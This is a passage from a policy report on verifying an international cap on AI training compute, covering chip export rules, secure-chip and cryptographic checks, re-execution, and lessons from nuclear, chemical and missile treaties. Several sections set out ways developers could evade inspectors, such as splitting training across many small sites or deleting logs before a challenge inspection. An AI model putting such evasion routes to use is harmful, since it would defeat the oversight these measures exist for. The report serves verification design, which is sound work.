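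A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts the practice. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing controls through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or about twenty other places. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones, and a data centre that starts serving such customers later also needs permission, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Those already serving them have 90 days to get a licence.

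The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", an American measure of chip speed. That equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A customer with 750 H100s would need 39 days to perform 10^24 FLOP. The rule would therefore do little to enforce the MIRI cap, though that is not its purpose. It also exempts recommendation systems for shops and social media, so officials will have to make sure that customers don't train other models on chips rented for recommendations.

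The rule's checks on customers would be more useful to a treaty than its threshold. Exporters are expected to keep records of how a data centre establishes who owns its customers, including those who rent through an intermediary. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Malaysia plans to go further and make its data centres disclose their AI chip imports and power use.

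The rule may not last. The bureau had previously advised that selling computing time was not an export, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had asked Congress for new powers over such services. China has threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. A government that expects more restrictions has a reason not to disclose the chips it can use, which would make its first declaration under a treaty harder to trust.

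Under a treaty, the country where the chips are would have to declare the data centre, so rented chips in a member state wouldn't be hidden from inspectors. The remaining danger is that a developer could rent chips in a country outside the treaty. The MIRI draft would deny such countries new chips, but they would keep the ones they already had.

### One training run on many sites

A developer could also split training across many small sites. Sixty-three clusters of 16 H100s contain 1,008 chips, and each cluster would be small enough to keep outside a monitored facility. If the clusters could train one model together at full speed, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in 29 days. At half the speed, they would need two months.

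Training a model across distant sites is difficult because chips in different cities exchange data much more slowly than chips in one rack. Letting each site work alone for longer before sharing its results reduces this problem considerably. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens using machines on three continents. By the usual formula, that took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, six times the amount at which the MIRI draft requires approval and about a seventeenth of its cap. The run is evidence that the method works, but the company did it openly with volunteers' machines, so it doesn't show whether such training could be kept secret.

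Inspectors enforcing the MIRI draft's ban on splitting clusters would have to show that 63 apparently unrelated owners were working together. Physical surveillance would be almost useless, since each site would use about as much power as a small shop. Network traffic would reveal more than it would for a single building, because model updates would have to travel between the sites over outside networks. An organiser would also need many buildings and more people, any of whom could disclose the training.

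Koopmanschap and Barten list better chips and training over slow connections among the trends that will make a given cap harder to enforce. Their analysis excludes consumer graphics cards, so it probably understates the problem if such cards become useful for large training runs.

### Why the experts disagree

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that finding hidden chips is the task most likely to become unmanageable as the amount of computation needed for a violation falls. At a monitored site, inspectors can check each chip however low the cap is, and they can cut the power as a last resort. Tracking new chips works the same way for a hundred as for a hundred thousand. But hidden sites become harder to find with every reduction, because they get smaller and more buildings resemble them.

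*Verifying International Agreements on AI* is more optimistic. It finds that states could eventually be confident that others are complying, and that they have no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. It relies on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies to find hidden sites, with satellite images as a supplement. Scher and colleagues also argue that verification is practical because frontier AI development needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips.

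The two sides mostly assume violations of different sizes. The optimistic report covers projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Three thousand H100s running for three months could perform about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, nine times the MIRI cap of 10^24. Such a project would need a large building and many staff, so the report's case for relying on human sources is reasonable. But about 1,000 H100s could pass the cap in about a month.

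How much undeclared sites matter depends on how much computation a dangerous model requires, which nobody knows. If it takes 10^26 FLOP, a hidden site with 1,000 H100s would need about eight years. To finish in three months, the owner would need around 32,000 and would have to conceal a site that satellites could detect. If 10^24 FLOP is enough, 1,000 chips in a warehouse could do it in a month, and the optimists' case that such a site would be found no longer applies. Algorithmic progress reduces the computation needed. At a threefold improvement each year, the requirement would fall from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP in a little over four years.

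## How much secrecy survives verification?

Inspectors can look for hidden sites without the owner's help, but at a declared site they need the operator to open its records. An honest operator may have good reasons to refuse, because the records that would prove its honesty can also contain trade secrets, customers' messages or military work.

### What inspectors could take away

A developer's architecture and training methods would be valuable to its competitors and easy to leak. A description of a better architecture might fit on one page, so an inspector could memorise it and a rival could use it in every model it trained afterwards. The parameters take up more space, but the 140 gigabytes of the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples would fit on a portable drive. Anyone who copied them would have the finished model without paying for training.

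Governments have other secrets to protect. A data centre that trains a translation model might also analyse satellite photographs for the army, so an inspector checking the model could learn that the site does military work. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, assumes that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that a treaty may have to cover it. It recommends keeping AI data centres away from sensitive sites where possible.

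Verification would affect the privacy of users, who have the least say in the matter. To check that chips spent a month answering chatbot users, inspectors would re-run some of the conversations, so the operator would have to keep them. Some of those conversations contain medical details or company documents, and some AI companies let customers choose to have nothing stored. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests deleting the data after a few days, letting large customers keep their own logs, or storing only a sample. Inspectors would choose the sample from hashes, without seeing the text, and the operator would store only the matching conversations. Storage would add roughly 0.01% or less to the cost of running the model, so the main objection is privacy.

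### How disclosure could help a violator

Suppose a developer finds an architecture that needs a third of the usual computation and describes it in its declaration. Under the later MIRI draft, the oversight body would pass the description to the United States and China. If it leaked from either country to the owner of a secret site with 1,000 H100s, the owner could cut the time needed to match a model trained with 10^24 FLOP from 29 days to about ten without adding any chips.

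A leaked training method is worse than a leaked model in that nobody can take it back and it makes all later training cheaper, while the model gives its new owner only one set of abilities.

Inspectors don't need to see the architecture to check the cap. A program on a sealed machine could use it to calculate the total compute and report whether that was below 10^24 FLOP. Secrecy is harder to keep if the treaty also restricts research, as the MIRI draft does, because someone has to judge whether an unfamiliar method belongs on the list of approved techniques, and a person who can judge a method can usually also explain it to others.

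### Daley's argument

When operators withhold information to protect their secrets, inspectors are left with more doubt. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) argues that the withholding and the doubt can make each other worse. His example is an agreement between the United States and China under which training runs above a set size would be legal as long as the state declared them in advance and allowed monitoring. A jointly governed technical office would compare records of chip use with chip inventories and could ask for access when they didn't match.

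Suppose the United States reports one figure a month for each data centre's chip use. China can't tell whether the total includes an undeclared run, so it asks for hourly figures. Those would make a hidden run easier to spot, but they would also show how often a laboratory starts an experiment and how often its chips break down, so the United States refuses. Opponents of the agreement in China then point to the remaining doubt and demand even more access, which makes the United States more worried about spying.

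Better software for analysing the data can find secrets as well as violations, so it doesn't necessarily help. Daley points out that a state also has to consider what another government with better software might learn from stored records years later. Combined with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers, even a narrow report on chip use could reveal when a laboratory expects to finish its next model.

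Daley builds on research about why arms control is rare. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how cooperation suffers when a technology has both civilian and military uses. Daley uses its comparison between missiles and biotechnology. A missile silo is large, fixed and easy to recognise, whereas a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of unrelated commercial secrets. A large training cluster is nearly as conspicuous as a silo, but inspectors would find it as hard to tell what the cluster is doing as to tell what a fermenter is producing.

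Daley also says that his argument depends on both governments valuing the warning they would get from each other's declarations. A government that expected a small lead in AI to become a permanent advantage would have little reason to give its rival any warning, however well the monitoring protected its secrets.

### Does it hold for every method?

Daley's argument applies well to power meters, at least if inspectors receive the raw readings. The test for hidden training needs at least two readings a second, and those readings also show when the site is busy and when its machines fail. The argument also applies to visits and interviews, because people remember things they had no need to know.

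Secrecy matters less for the chip register. A rival can learn from a list of sites and chips how much computing power a country has and where it is, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers this much less sensitive than parameters and algorithms, which a competitor could use directly. The paper notes that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, although an enemy could have used this information to choose targets.

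Re-execution can provide more assurance without exposing more secrets. If 1% of a training record is false, re-running 300 random segments instead of 30 raises the chance of detection from 26% to 95%. If a sealed machine does the work and reports only a single verdict at the end, the extra checking takes more computing time but reveals no additional secrets to inspectors. This only works if the developer trusts the machine, which has to hold the developer's code, data and parameters.

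National intelligence gathering doesn't quite fit the pattern either, because the target hasn't agreed to reveal anything. But it creates a different conflict, since measures that protect AI companies' models from thieves also make it harder for foreign agencies to break in and check whether the companies are complying.

Daley describes a real danger for some methods but doesn't claim that it makes agreement impossible. He proposes that negotiators design each method so that the answer about compliance can be separated from everything else and the inspected state can check what was collected and kept, which he calls "filterability". The main technical proposals all try to achieve this separation. Daley mentions research that reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but he considers it unproven that a whole system could withstand a hostile state.

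### Supervised access on site

In the simplest arrangement, the operator puts its code and data on a computer with no network connection. Inspectors read them while the operator's staff watch and check that nobody leaves with a storage device. This needs no new technology. It protects the parameters, because nobody can memorise 70 billion numbers, but it doesn't protect a clever training method, which an inspector could remember.

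Inspectors could agree to live in isolation for a time after the visit. This would protect secrets that soon go out of date, but it is a lot to ask. Alternatively, an AI system could do the inspection. Unlike a fixed test, it could follow up on anything odd, and its memory could be erased afterwards. Nobody knows when such systems will be reliable enough, and both governments would have to trust the one used.

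*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes another arrangement, in which the inspectors never see the code. The company loads its declaration onto a computer, and an employee who worked on the project reads the relevant part. Representatives of both sides sit in the room but can't see the screen. The employee can later tell the inspectors in private if something was false. The inspectors take away only a hash, which proves that the employee read the same declaration the company filed. The employee learns little new, so the arrangement adds assurance while giving up almost no secrecy. But the inspectors learn nothing if the company has chosen a loyal employee who is willing to lie.

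### Yes-or-no answers from a secure chip

Confidential computing, a security feature of some AI chips, could let a program carry out the inspection instead of a person. The developer and the inspectors would first agree on the program and examine its code. The developer would then send its model in encrypted form, and the inspectors would do the same with their test. The chip would decrypt both only for that program, run the test, and sign the result so that both sides knew which program had produced it.

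A yes-or-no answer contains one bit of information, while a 140-gigabyte model contains about 1.1 × 10^12 bits. At a thousand answers a day, copying the model through such answers would take about three million years.

Smaller secrets are easier to extract. If inspectors could choose their own questions, they could ask whether the model has more than 64 layers, then more than 32 or 96, and so on, finding the exact number between 1 and 128 in seven answers. The developer therefore has to control the questions as well as the length of the answers. But if it could read every test in advance, it could prepare a model to pass. A compromise is to let inspectors keep the test secret while the agreed program limits what the test can do. For example, the program could let the test run the model but not read individual parameters.

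Lucid Computing, a start-up, is developing software that would report whether a chip is running a particular model or training one, according to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification*. It gives outsiders only a yes-or-no answer. Another company, Amodo Design, re-runs parts of a data centre's work and compares the results. Both approaches require the inspected party to cooperate.

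It is less certain that the secret would be safe on the chip itself. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of chips from leading companies. In 2020, for example, a graduate student with a laptop defeated a security component made by Intel. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that leading AI chips lack a separate section used only for security, which would be easier to protect.

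### A jointly checked data centre

Re-running training on a cluster that both sides trust would avoid the need to secure every chip in the world. Harack and colleagues combine such a cluster with simple monitoring devices in ordinary data centres. The devices would collect evidence about what the chips did, and the trusted cluster would analyse it without revealing its contents.

Putting one room inside another could address the two governments' worries about rigged machines and leaked secrets. The inspectors would supply and operate the computers in the inner room, and the developer's government would control the outer room. Its guards would watch the cables and check people for storage devices as they left, and it might line the walls with metal to block radio signals. After the re-run, the guards would let out a single verdict.

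The inspectors also need suitable chips. If a Chinese developer trained its model on Huawei chips, American inspectors could buy the same chips from a supplier they distrust, or ask the developer to convert its code for other chips. They could also imitate the Huawei chips in software, but one expert interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimated that this would cost about 10,000 times as much as using the real ones. The example run has 10,000 segments, so imitating the chips for a single segment would cost about as much as the entire run.

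Harack and colleagues rate rules on data-centre computation as unverifiable today, but verifiable after five years of serious effort. For AI in weapons, they expect only limited verification after the same effort. They also discuss putting the joint facility on neutral ground. That might reassure both inspectors and governments, but a developer would have to send its most valuable files abroad.

### Cryptographic proofs

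Unlike the other methods, a zero-knowledge proof, which hides the inputs of a calculation, could let the developer keep its parameters on its own computers without the inspector having to trust those computers. The developer would send the inspector only the proof, and a false statement would almost certainly fail the check whatever hardware produced it.

In *zkLLMPoT*, which covers only finished models, the developer first sends the inspector a cryptographic commitment that fixes the model's parameters without revealing them. The inspector chooses the test texts only after this, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. The developer then runs the model on the texts and proves that the committed parameters produced the claimed score. In tests of the model's main operations on 512-token texts, creating the proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters,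 and checking it took less than half a second.

The method protects the model's parameters, but the inspector has to know its architecture, which may be more dangerous if it spreads.

Proofs of the training itself are slow to produce. An earlier system cited in *zkLLMPoT* needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step of VGG-11, an image-recognition model. Even at that rate, proving the roughly 575,000 steps of the compliant run in the earlier examples would take more than 16 years, and each step of a 70-billion-parameter model involves far more arithmetic than a step of VGG-11. Another system took around 100 hours to prove a privacy property of training on a small collection of images.

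Proofs about finished models let inspectors confirm a model's test results without seeing its parameters, but re-execution in a joint facility is more practical for checking the cap.

### Who builds the equipment, and who checks it?

Apart from cryptographic proofs, these methods depend on equipment that each side could suspect the other of tampering with. A chip's manufacturer usually holds the digital key needed to approve changes to the chip's firmware. If a treaty relied on Nvidia chips in China, Nvidia, an American company, could in principle approve an update that made the chips report more than the treaty allowed. The parties could cancel that key and give the authority to a body they both trust, but they would still have to worry about tampering in the chip's circuits.

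To check the circuits, inspectors can take chips at random, strip them layer by layer, photograph each layer with an electron microscope and compare the pictures with the design. Modern chips have up to 100 layers, and the process destroys them. If someone had altered 1% of the chips, inspectors would need to examine about 300 for a 95% chance of finding an altered one. At $30,000 each, 300 H100s would cost $9 million, which the members of a treaty could afford.

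A flaw in the original design would be worse, because every chip would match the drawings. Finding it requires experts to study the drawings, which are among the chip company's most valuable secrets. This repeats Daley's problem, because protecting the AI developer's secrets would require Nvidia or Huawei to reveal its own. That is a good reason to use power meters and other simple devices where possible. Both sides could agree on one public design and take apart as many of the devices as they liked.

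In 2025, China publicly objected to possible tracking in American chips. That May, the Republican senator Tom Cotton had introduced a bill to require location checks on AI chips under export controls, to help officials detect smuggling. In July, the White House's AI Action Plan also recommended exploring location checks. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a less powerful chip made for the Chinese market. The agency cited calls in Congress for tracking and claims that Nvidia already had the technology to locate chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors. A few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that chips should never have hidden access or remote off switches, because criminals and hostile states could use them too.

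The dispute was about export controls that one country imposed on another. A treaty could give both countries the same equipment and the same rights to inspect it. It could also let inspectors know about the chips without being able to disable them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that chips could need regular licences to keep working. The operator's own country would issue the licences, and inspectors would monitor how many it issued. This would answer the Chinese objection to remote shutdown, though not the objection to revealing where the chips are.

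Neither China nor the United States seems ready to rely on such equipment. Free Times reports that China remains sceptical of Western verification technology and that the US government considers the available tools too immature for an international treaty. A joint trial on a few hundred chips, with each side trying to break the other's devices, would test both objections at little risk to either's secrets.

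### The methods compared

| Method | What the inspector learns | What the operator reveals | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register and site visits | How many chips there are and where | Computing capacity and locations | Usable now |
| Supervised reading of code and data | Whether they match the declaration | Anything an inspector can remember | Usable now |
| Employee checks the declaration | Whether the employee reports a falsehood | Almost nothing new | Usable soon, if employees are honest |
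| Raw power readings | Whether the pattern looks like training | When the site is busy and when chips fail | Tested in simulation |
| Yes-or-no answer from a secure chip | The answer to an agreed question | The answer, plus anything a security flaw leaks | On sale, but doubtful against a state |
| Re-execution in a joint data centre | Whether the sampled training matches the record | One verdict, if the files stay inside | Several years of work |
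| Cryptographic proof about a finished model | The model's score on chosen texts | The score and the architecture | Prototype |
| Cryptographic proof of the whole training | Whether the declared training produced the model | Only the declared facts, in principle | Small models only |

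## What happened to reporting and inspection under earlier arms treaties?

Nobody has yet used these methods to enforce a limit on AI training. But under arms treaties, governments have spent decades declaring weapons and dangerous materials to each other and letting inspectors count them, and they have run into many of the same difficulties.

### Nuclear accounting

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons aren't diverting material from power stations and laboratories to make weapons. According to NTI, an American nuclear security non-profit, a government measures the nuclear material its facilities receive, produce, ship and lose, and reports the totals to the IAEA. Inspectors then check the report on site. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 such checks at over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

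The basic calculation is close to the one for the chip register:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Chips can be counted, but plutonium is often dissolved in acid, so a plant has to estimate the amount from samples. Suppose a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, roughly the planned capacity of Japan's Rokkasho plant, and its measurements are off by 1%. Its records could show 80 kilograms missing when none was stolen, or someone could steal 80 kilograms and blame the measurements.

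The IAEA's Safeguards Glossary defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. For highly enriched uranium, it is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that matters for a bomb. For plutonium, it is 8 kilograms, so the error at this plant could hide ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also use cameras and seals.

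The glossary estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal parts for a bomb, assuming that it had already built and tested everything else. Inspectors aim to detect a diversion within about that time. The last column below shows how many H100s would reach the MIRI cap of 10^24 FLOP equally fast:

| Material | Time to make bomb parts | H100s that reach 10^24 FLOP in that time |
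|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days | 2,900 to 4,100 |
| Pure compounds of either | 1 to 3 weeks | 1,400 to 4,100 |
| Either one in used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | 320 to 960 |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months | 80 to 320 |

An AI treaty could set similar goals, with 10^24 FLOP as the significant quantity and the time a site needs to perform that much computation as the detection time. Inspectors could then visit a site with 300 chips about every three months. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach that total in seven hours, which is shorter than any detection time in the IAEA's table, so it would need continuous monitoring.

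These goals can vary between states. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, slower detection may be acceptable where the IAEA has concluded that a state has no undeclared material or activities.

The glossary also lists ways to hide a diversion, such as borrowing material from another plant during an inspection or replacing real fuel with dummies. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case describe the second method, carried out with dummy servers. Inspectors can make borrowing harder by visiting several sites on the same day, and this would work for chips too.

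### What the accounts missed in Iraq

Iraq had accepted IAEA safeguards, and inspectors visited its main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year. They found the declared fuel where it should have been. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that the routine inspections didn't cover.

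The IAEA's agreements covered all of a state's peaceful nuclear material, declared or not, but in practice the agency had concentrated on declared facilities. In 1993 it began a reform to check that states' declarations were complete as well as correct, which led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that accepts the protocol must also report related activities, such as mining uranium and making centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit places with no declared material, usually at a day's notice, and wipe surfaces to test for traces of uranium or plutonium.

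The IAEA's conclusions depend on the access it has. For 2024, it concluded only that declared nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 31 states that had a comprehensive safeguards agreement but no Additional Protocol, according to Energy Jobline (2025). If a state has accepted the protocol, the agency can conclude that all of the state's nuclear material is in peaceful use. It first did so in 1999, eight years after the discoveries in Iraq.

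The AI equivalents of centrifuge parts would be memory for AI chips, fast network switches and large cooling units. Reports on who buys these could lead inspectors to an undeclared data centre. Negotiators could require such reports from the start, rather than waiting until a hidden programme is discovered, as happened with Iraq.

Inspectors can also lose track of material they have already counted. When Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, more than ten significant quantities. By November inspectors had returned to almost all the undamaged facilities, but the IAEA (2025) was still waiting for Iran's report on the damaged ones and the material there. The MIRI draft allows military force as a last resort. An attack on a data centre would destroy many chips, but inspectors might no longer know where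 the rest were.

### Chemical plants and Syria's declaration

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, has to deal with lawful industry much as an AI treaty would. It sorts chemicals into three schedules. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) follow separate rules for each schedule, plus a fourth set for other chemical plants. Schedule 1 is for chemicals with little or no peaceful purpose, as WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) explains. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, which armies used as a poison gas in the First World War and companies now use to make plastics.

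Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in a year has to declare it, and inspectors can visit if production exceeds 200 tonnes. The MIRI draft's reporting threshold and cap are also set by quantity, but the convention has no cap on making Schedule 3 chemicals, such as phosgene, for peaceful purposes.

Inspectors have visited chemical companies thousands of times, around 240 times a year before the pandemic. A company can cover sensitive equipment if it finds another way to answer the inspectors' questions. This is good evidence that private firms can tolerate international inspections, although few chemical plants hold secrets as valuable as a frontier AI model.

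The system worked much less well when a government left weapons out of its declaration. Syria joined the convention in 2013 after a nerve-agent attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed more than 1,000 people by American estimates. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. But in 2017 sarin attacks hit Ltamenah in northern Syria, and in 2020 the OPCW blamed the government. Al-bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) concluded that Syria had either hidden some of its sarin or started making it again.

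An OPCW team had been asking about gaps in Syria's declaration since 2014. It raised 26 issues and settled seven of them while President Bashar al-Assad was in power. OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, but this didn't produce the missing weapons. According to al-bab's *Syria's non-compliance over chemical weapons causes a dilemma* (2020), the Chemical Weapons Convention assumes that a state willing to join is also likely to comply, and it has no real means of enforcement.

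After Assad fell in December 2024, Syria's new government let inspectors search. In 2026 they found undeclared munitions, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta (Global Issues, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria, including type used in notorious Ghouta massacre*, 2026). In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, its first such verification in Syria since 2014. Syria has also handed over more than 100,000 documents, according to Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons*.

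The OPCW was right to doubt Syria's 2013 declaration, but finding these weapons took more than twelve years and a change of government. The rest of the search may now stall for lack of money. Koblentz (2026), in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, reports that several members, above all the United States, have not paid their dues on time, and that the OPCW may have to cut back its work in Syria.

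### The inspection nobody requested

Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, and the accused state can't refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. Inspectors give at least 12 hours' notice of their arrival, and the state then has up to 108 hours to let them into the site.

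The notice and the wait could add up to five days, long enough for 5,800 H100s to complete a run at the MIRI cap. The operator would also have time to delete the model and the logs. Removing thousands of chips unnoticed would be much harder, because inspectors can watch the exits while they wait.

No state has requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention in nearly three decades, even against Syria. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one in April 2018. Instead, they launched air strikes a week after a chemical attack in Douma.

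A government may hesitate to request an inspection because it would have to reveal intelligence, or because finding nothing would embarrass it. States also don't make such requests when a great power protects the suspect, as Russia protected Assad, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, an analysis from the Alva Myrdal Centre, a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University. Under an AI treaty, the suspect might itself be a great power.

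The proposed solution is to let unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. This would remove the political obstacle, but the trigger would have to be reliable. Three false alarms a day, the rate in the basic power test, would require constant inspections.

A state could still refuse to admit inspectors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests treating a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation. The other parties could then respond without having to prove what the site contained.

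### Biological weapons reports that nobody checks

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. Since 1987 its members have filed annual reports, called confidence-building measures, on matters such as high-security laboratories, vaccine plants and unusual disease outbreaks. The Soviet Union filed these reports but left out its large, secret biological weapons programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

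Until about 2020, fewer than half the members filed a report in a typical year. The share rose to somewhat more than half in the early 2020s. With participation this low, a missing report means very little. A small country with no high-security laboratory may have nobody to fill in the form. For late reports to serve as a warning, an AI oversight body would need nearly every state to report on time. To make this easier, it could let states without large clusters file a single sentence saying they have none.

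Members of the Biological Weapons Convention tried for years to agree on a protocol with inspections, but the talks collapsed in 2001. In War on the Rocks, Daley partly blames disputes over commercial confidentiality, defensive research and export controls, all of which AI negotiators would also face.

### Counting missiles

The United States and the Soviet Union usually inspected each other directly. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated a class of missiles that included the Soviet SS-20. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, thirty American inspectors lived next to a missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

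Watching the factory gate at Votkinsk was not enough, because the banned SS-20 had the same first stage as the legal SS-25. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) describes how inspectors told the two missiles apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. The United States later accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile from another manufacturer, and left the treaty in 2019. Inspections had ended in 2001, but even permanent monitoring at Votkinsk would not have covered a different factory.

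New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. The two countries exchanged detailed data twice a year, gave every missile an identification number, and notified each other when missiles moved or changed status. Each could inspect the other up to 18 times a year. By early 2023 they had conducted 328 inspections and exchanged about 25,000 notifications.

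An inspection at a missile base worked a little like re-executing a training run. The host first declared how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then chose one missile, and the host opened it so they could count the warheads, which were covered to hide how they were built. Because the host had to declare every missile before it knew which one the inspectors would choose, a false number for any of them could have been discovered.

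Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the United States stopped sharing its own data and notifications in response. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) names Russia's war in Ukraine and American worries about China's nuclear build-up as key obstacles to an extension.

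Satellites can still count missile silos and submarines, but they can't see how many warheads are inside a missile. If a missile has room for ten warheads and carries four, a cautious planner on the other side may now have to assume it carries ten. An AI treaty could lose its inspections in the same way. Satellites would still show the large data centres, but each government would have to guess what the chips inside were doing.

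### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven.

To illustrate how much the difference between three and seven visits mattered, suppose that ten of 100 unexplained tremors in a year were secret tests. Inspectors who picked tremors at random would have a 27% chance of reaching at least one test with three visits and a 53% chance with seven. In reality, they would have picked the most suspicious tremors and probably done better.

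No calculation can show whether a 27% chance of getting caught would deter a government. Daley writes that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The two sides also disagreed about how inspections would work and how the treaty should be worded, so a compromise of five might not have been enough.

The treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in August 1963 did not ban underground nuclear tests, and the two countries went on to conduct more than a thousand of them. American officials had feared that weak inspections would let the Soviet Union carry out a few secret tests, but without a complete ban it could test underground openly and as often as it liked.

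For AI, the dispute might be over whether to re-run 30 segments of a training run or 300. Political leaders would have to weigh the remaining doubt against what the other side would do without an agreement.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The record is encouraging for the chip register. Inspectors can count chips more precisely than they can measure dissolved plutonium, and only a few factories make advanced chips. A team at the gate of a chip-packaging plant could do much the same job as the inspectors at Votkinsk.

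Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy analyst, and Christopher LaRoche, a political scientist, are less optimistic. In a Foreign Affairs essay, published in Russian by Minval Politika as *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ*, they argue that nuclear material is much easier to track than the components of AI. This is certainly true of models and training methods, which anyone can copy, but less so of advanced chips. They also point out that private companies build most AI, faster than governments can regulate it. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026), LaRoche and Panda call for governing AI at home before aiming for international frameworks. An international register would depend on that domestic work anyway, since states would have to collect their declarations from companies.

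Past computation is much harder to detect than past nuclear work. Inspectors found uranium particles at three undeclared sites in Iran more than fifteen years after the work there had ended. The IAEA concluded that the sites had been part of a secret nuclear programme, although it could not determine whether the material remained outside safeguards. A chip that trained a prohibited model last year looks the same as one that answered chatbot questions. If the operator has deleted the model and the logs, inspectors need evidence recorded during the training.

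Andersson Sundén and colleagues contrast a group of AI chips, which can train medical models as well as cyberweapons, with sarin, which has no civilian use. Phosgene, which does have civilian uses, would be a fairer comparison, and the Chemical Weapons Convention handles it reasonably well. But a chemical plant usually needs new equipment or cleaning before it can make something else, while an operator can switch chips from running a chatbot to training a model by loading different software. Inspectors would therefore learn very little about how chips are used from an annual visit, even if that may be enough for a chemical plant.

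An AI treaty's rules would also go out of date faster than the chemical weapons convention's. Andersson Sundén and colleagues find that the convention's 1997 procedures still largely work, whereas AI capabilities change in cycles of six to 24 months. Even so, Britain called in October 2026 for members to update chemical verification for new technology, including at a review conference in 2028, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*. If an AI treaty's rules were updated only at a conference every five years, they could fall several generations of models behind.

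Inspectors would also be harder to recruit, because an oversight body would be competing with AI companies for the people those companies most want to keep. Nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

Help Net Security raises the more basic objection that AI has no equivalent of the neutrons that distinguished the two missiles. A model's parameters and code show no outward sign of whether it would obey a command to stop. This is a serious problem for a treaty about how military AI behaves, but less so for a limit on training compute, which inspectors can check against chips and electricity.

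### Which inspectors, and which definitions?

The Alva Myrdal Centre's database covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties used their own inspectors 95% of the time. In treaties with more members, inspectors came from an international institution 47.4% of the time, and those inspectors relied on remote monitoring eight to nine times as often. These figures don't measure how well the arrangements worked. The MIRI draft would combine both models, with an international body and a guaranteed role for American and Chinese inspectors.

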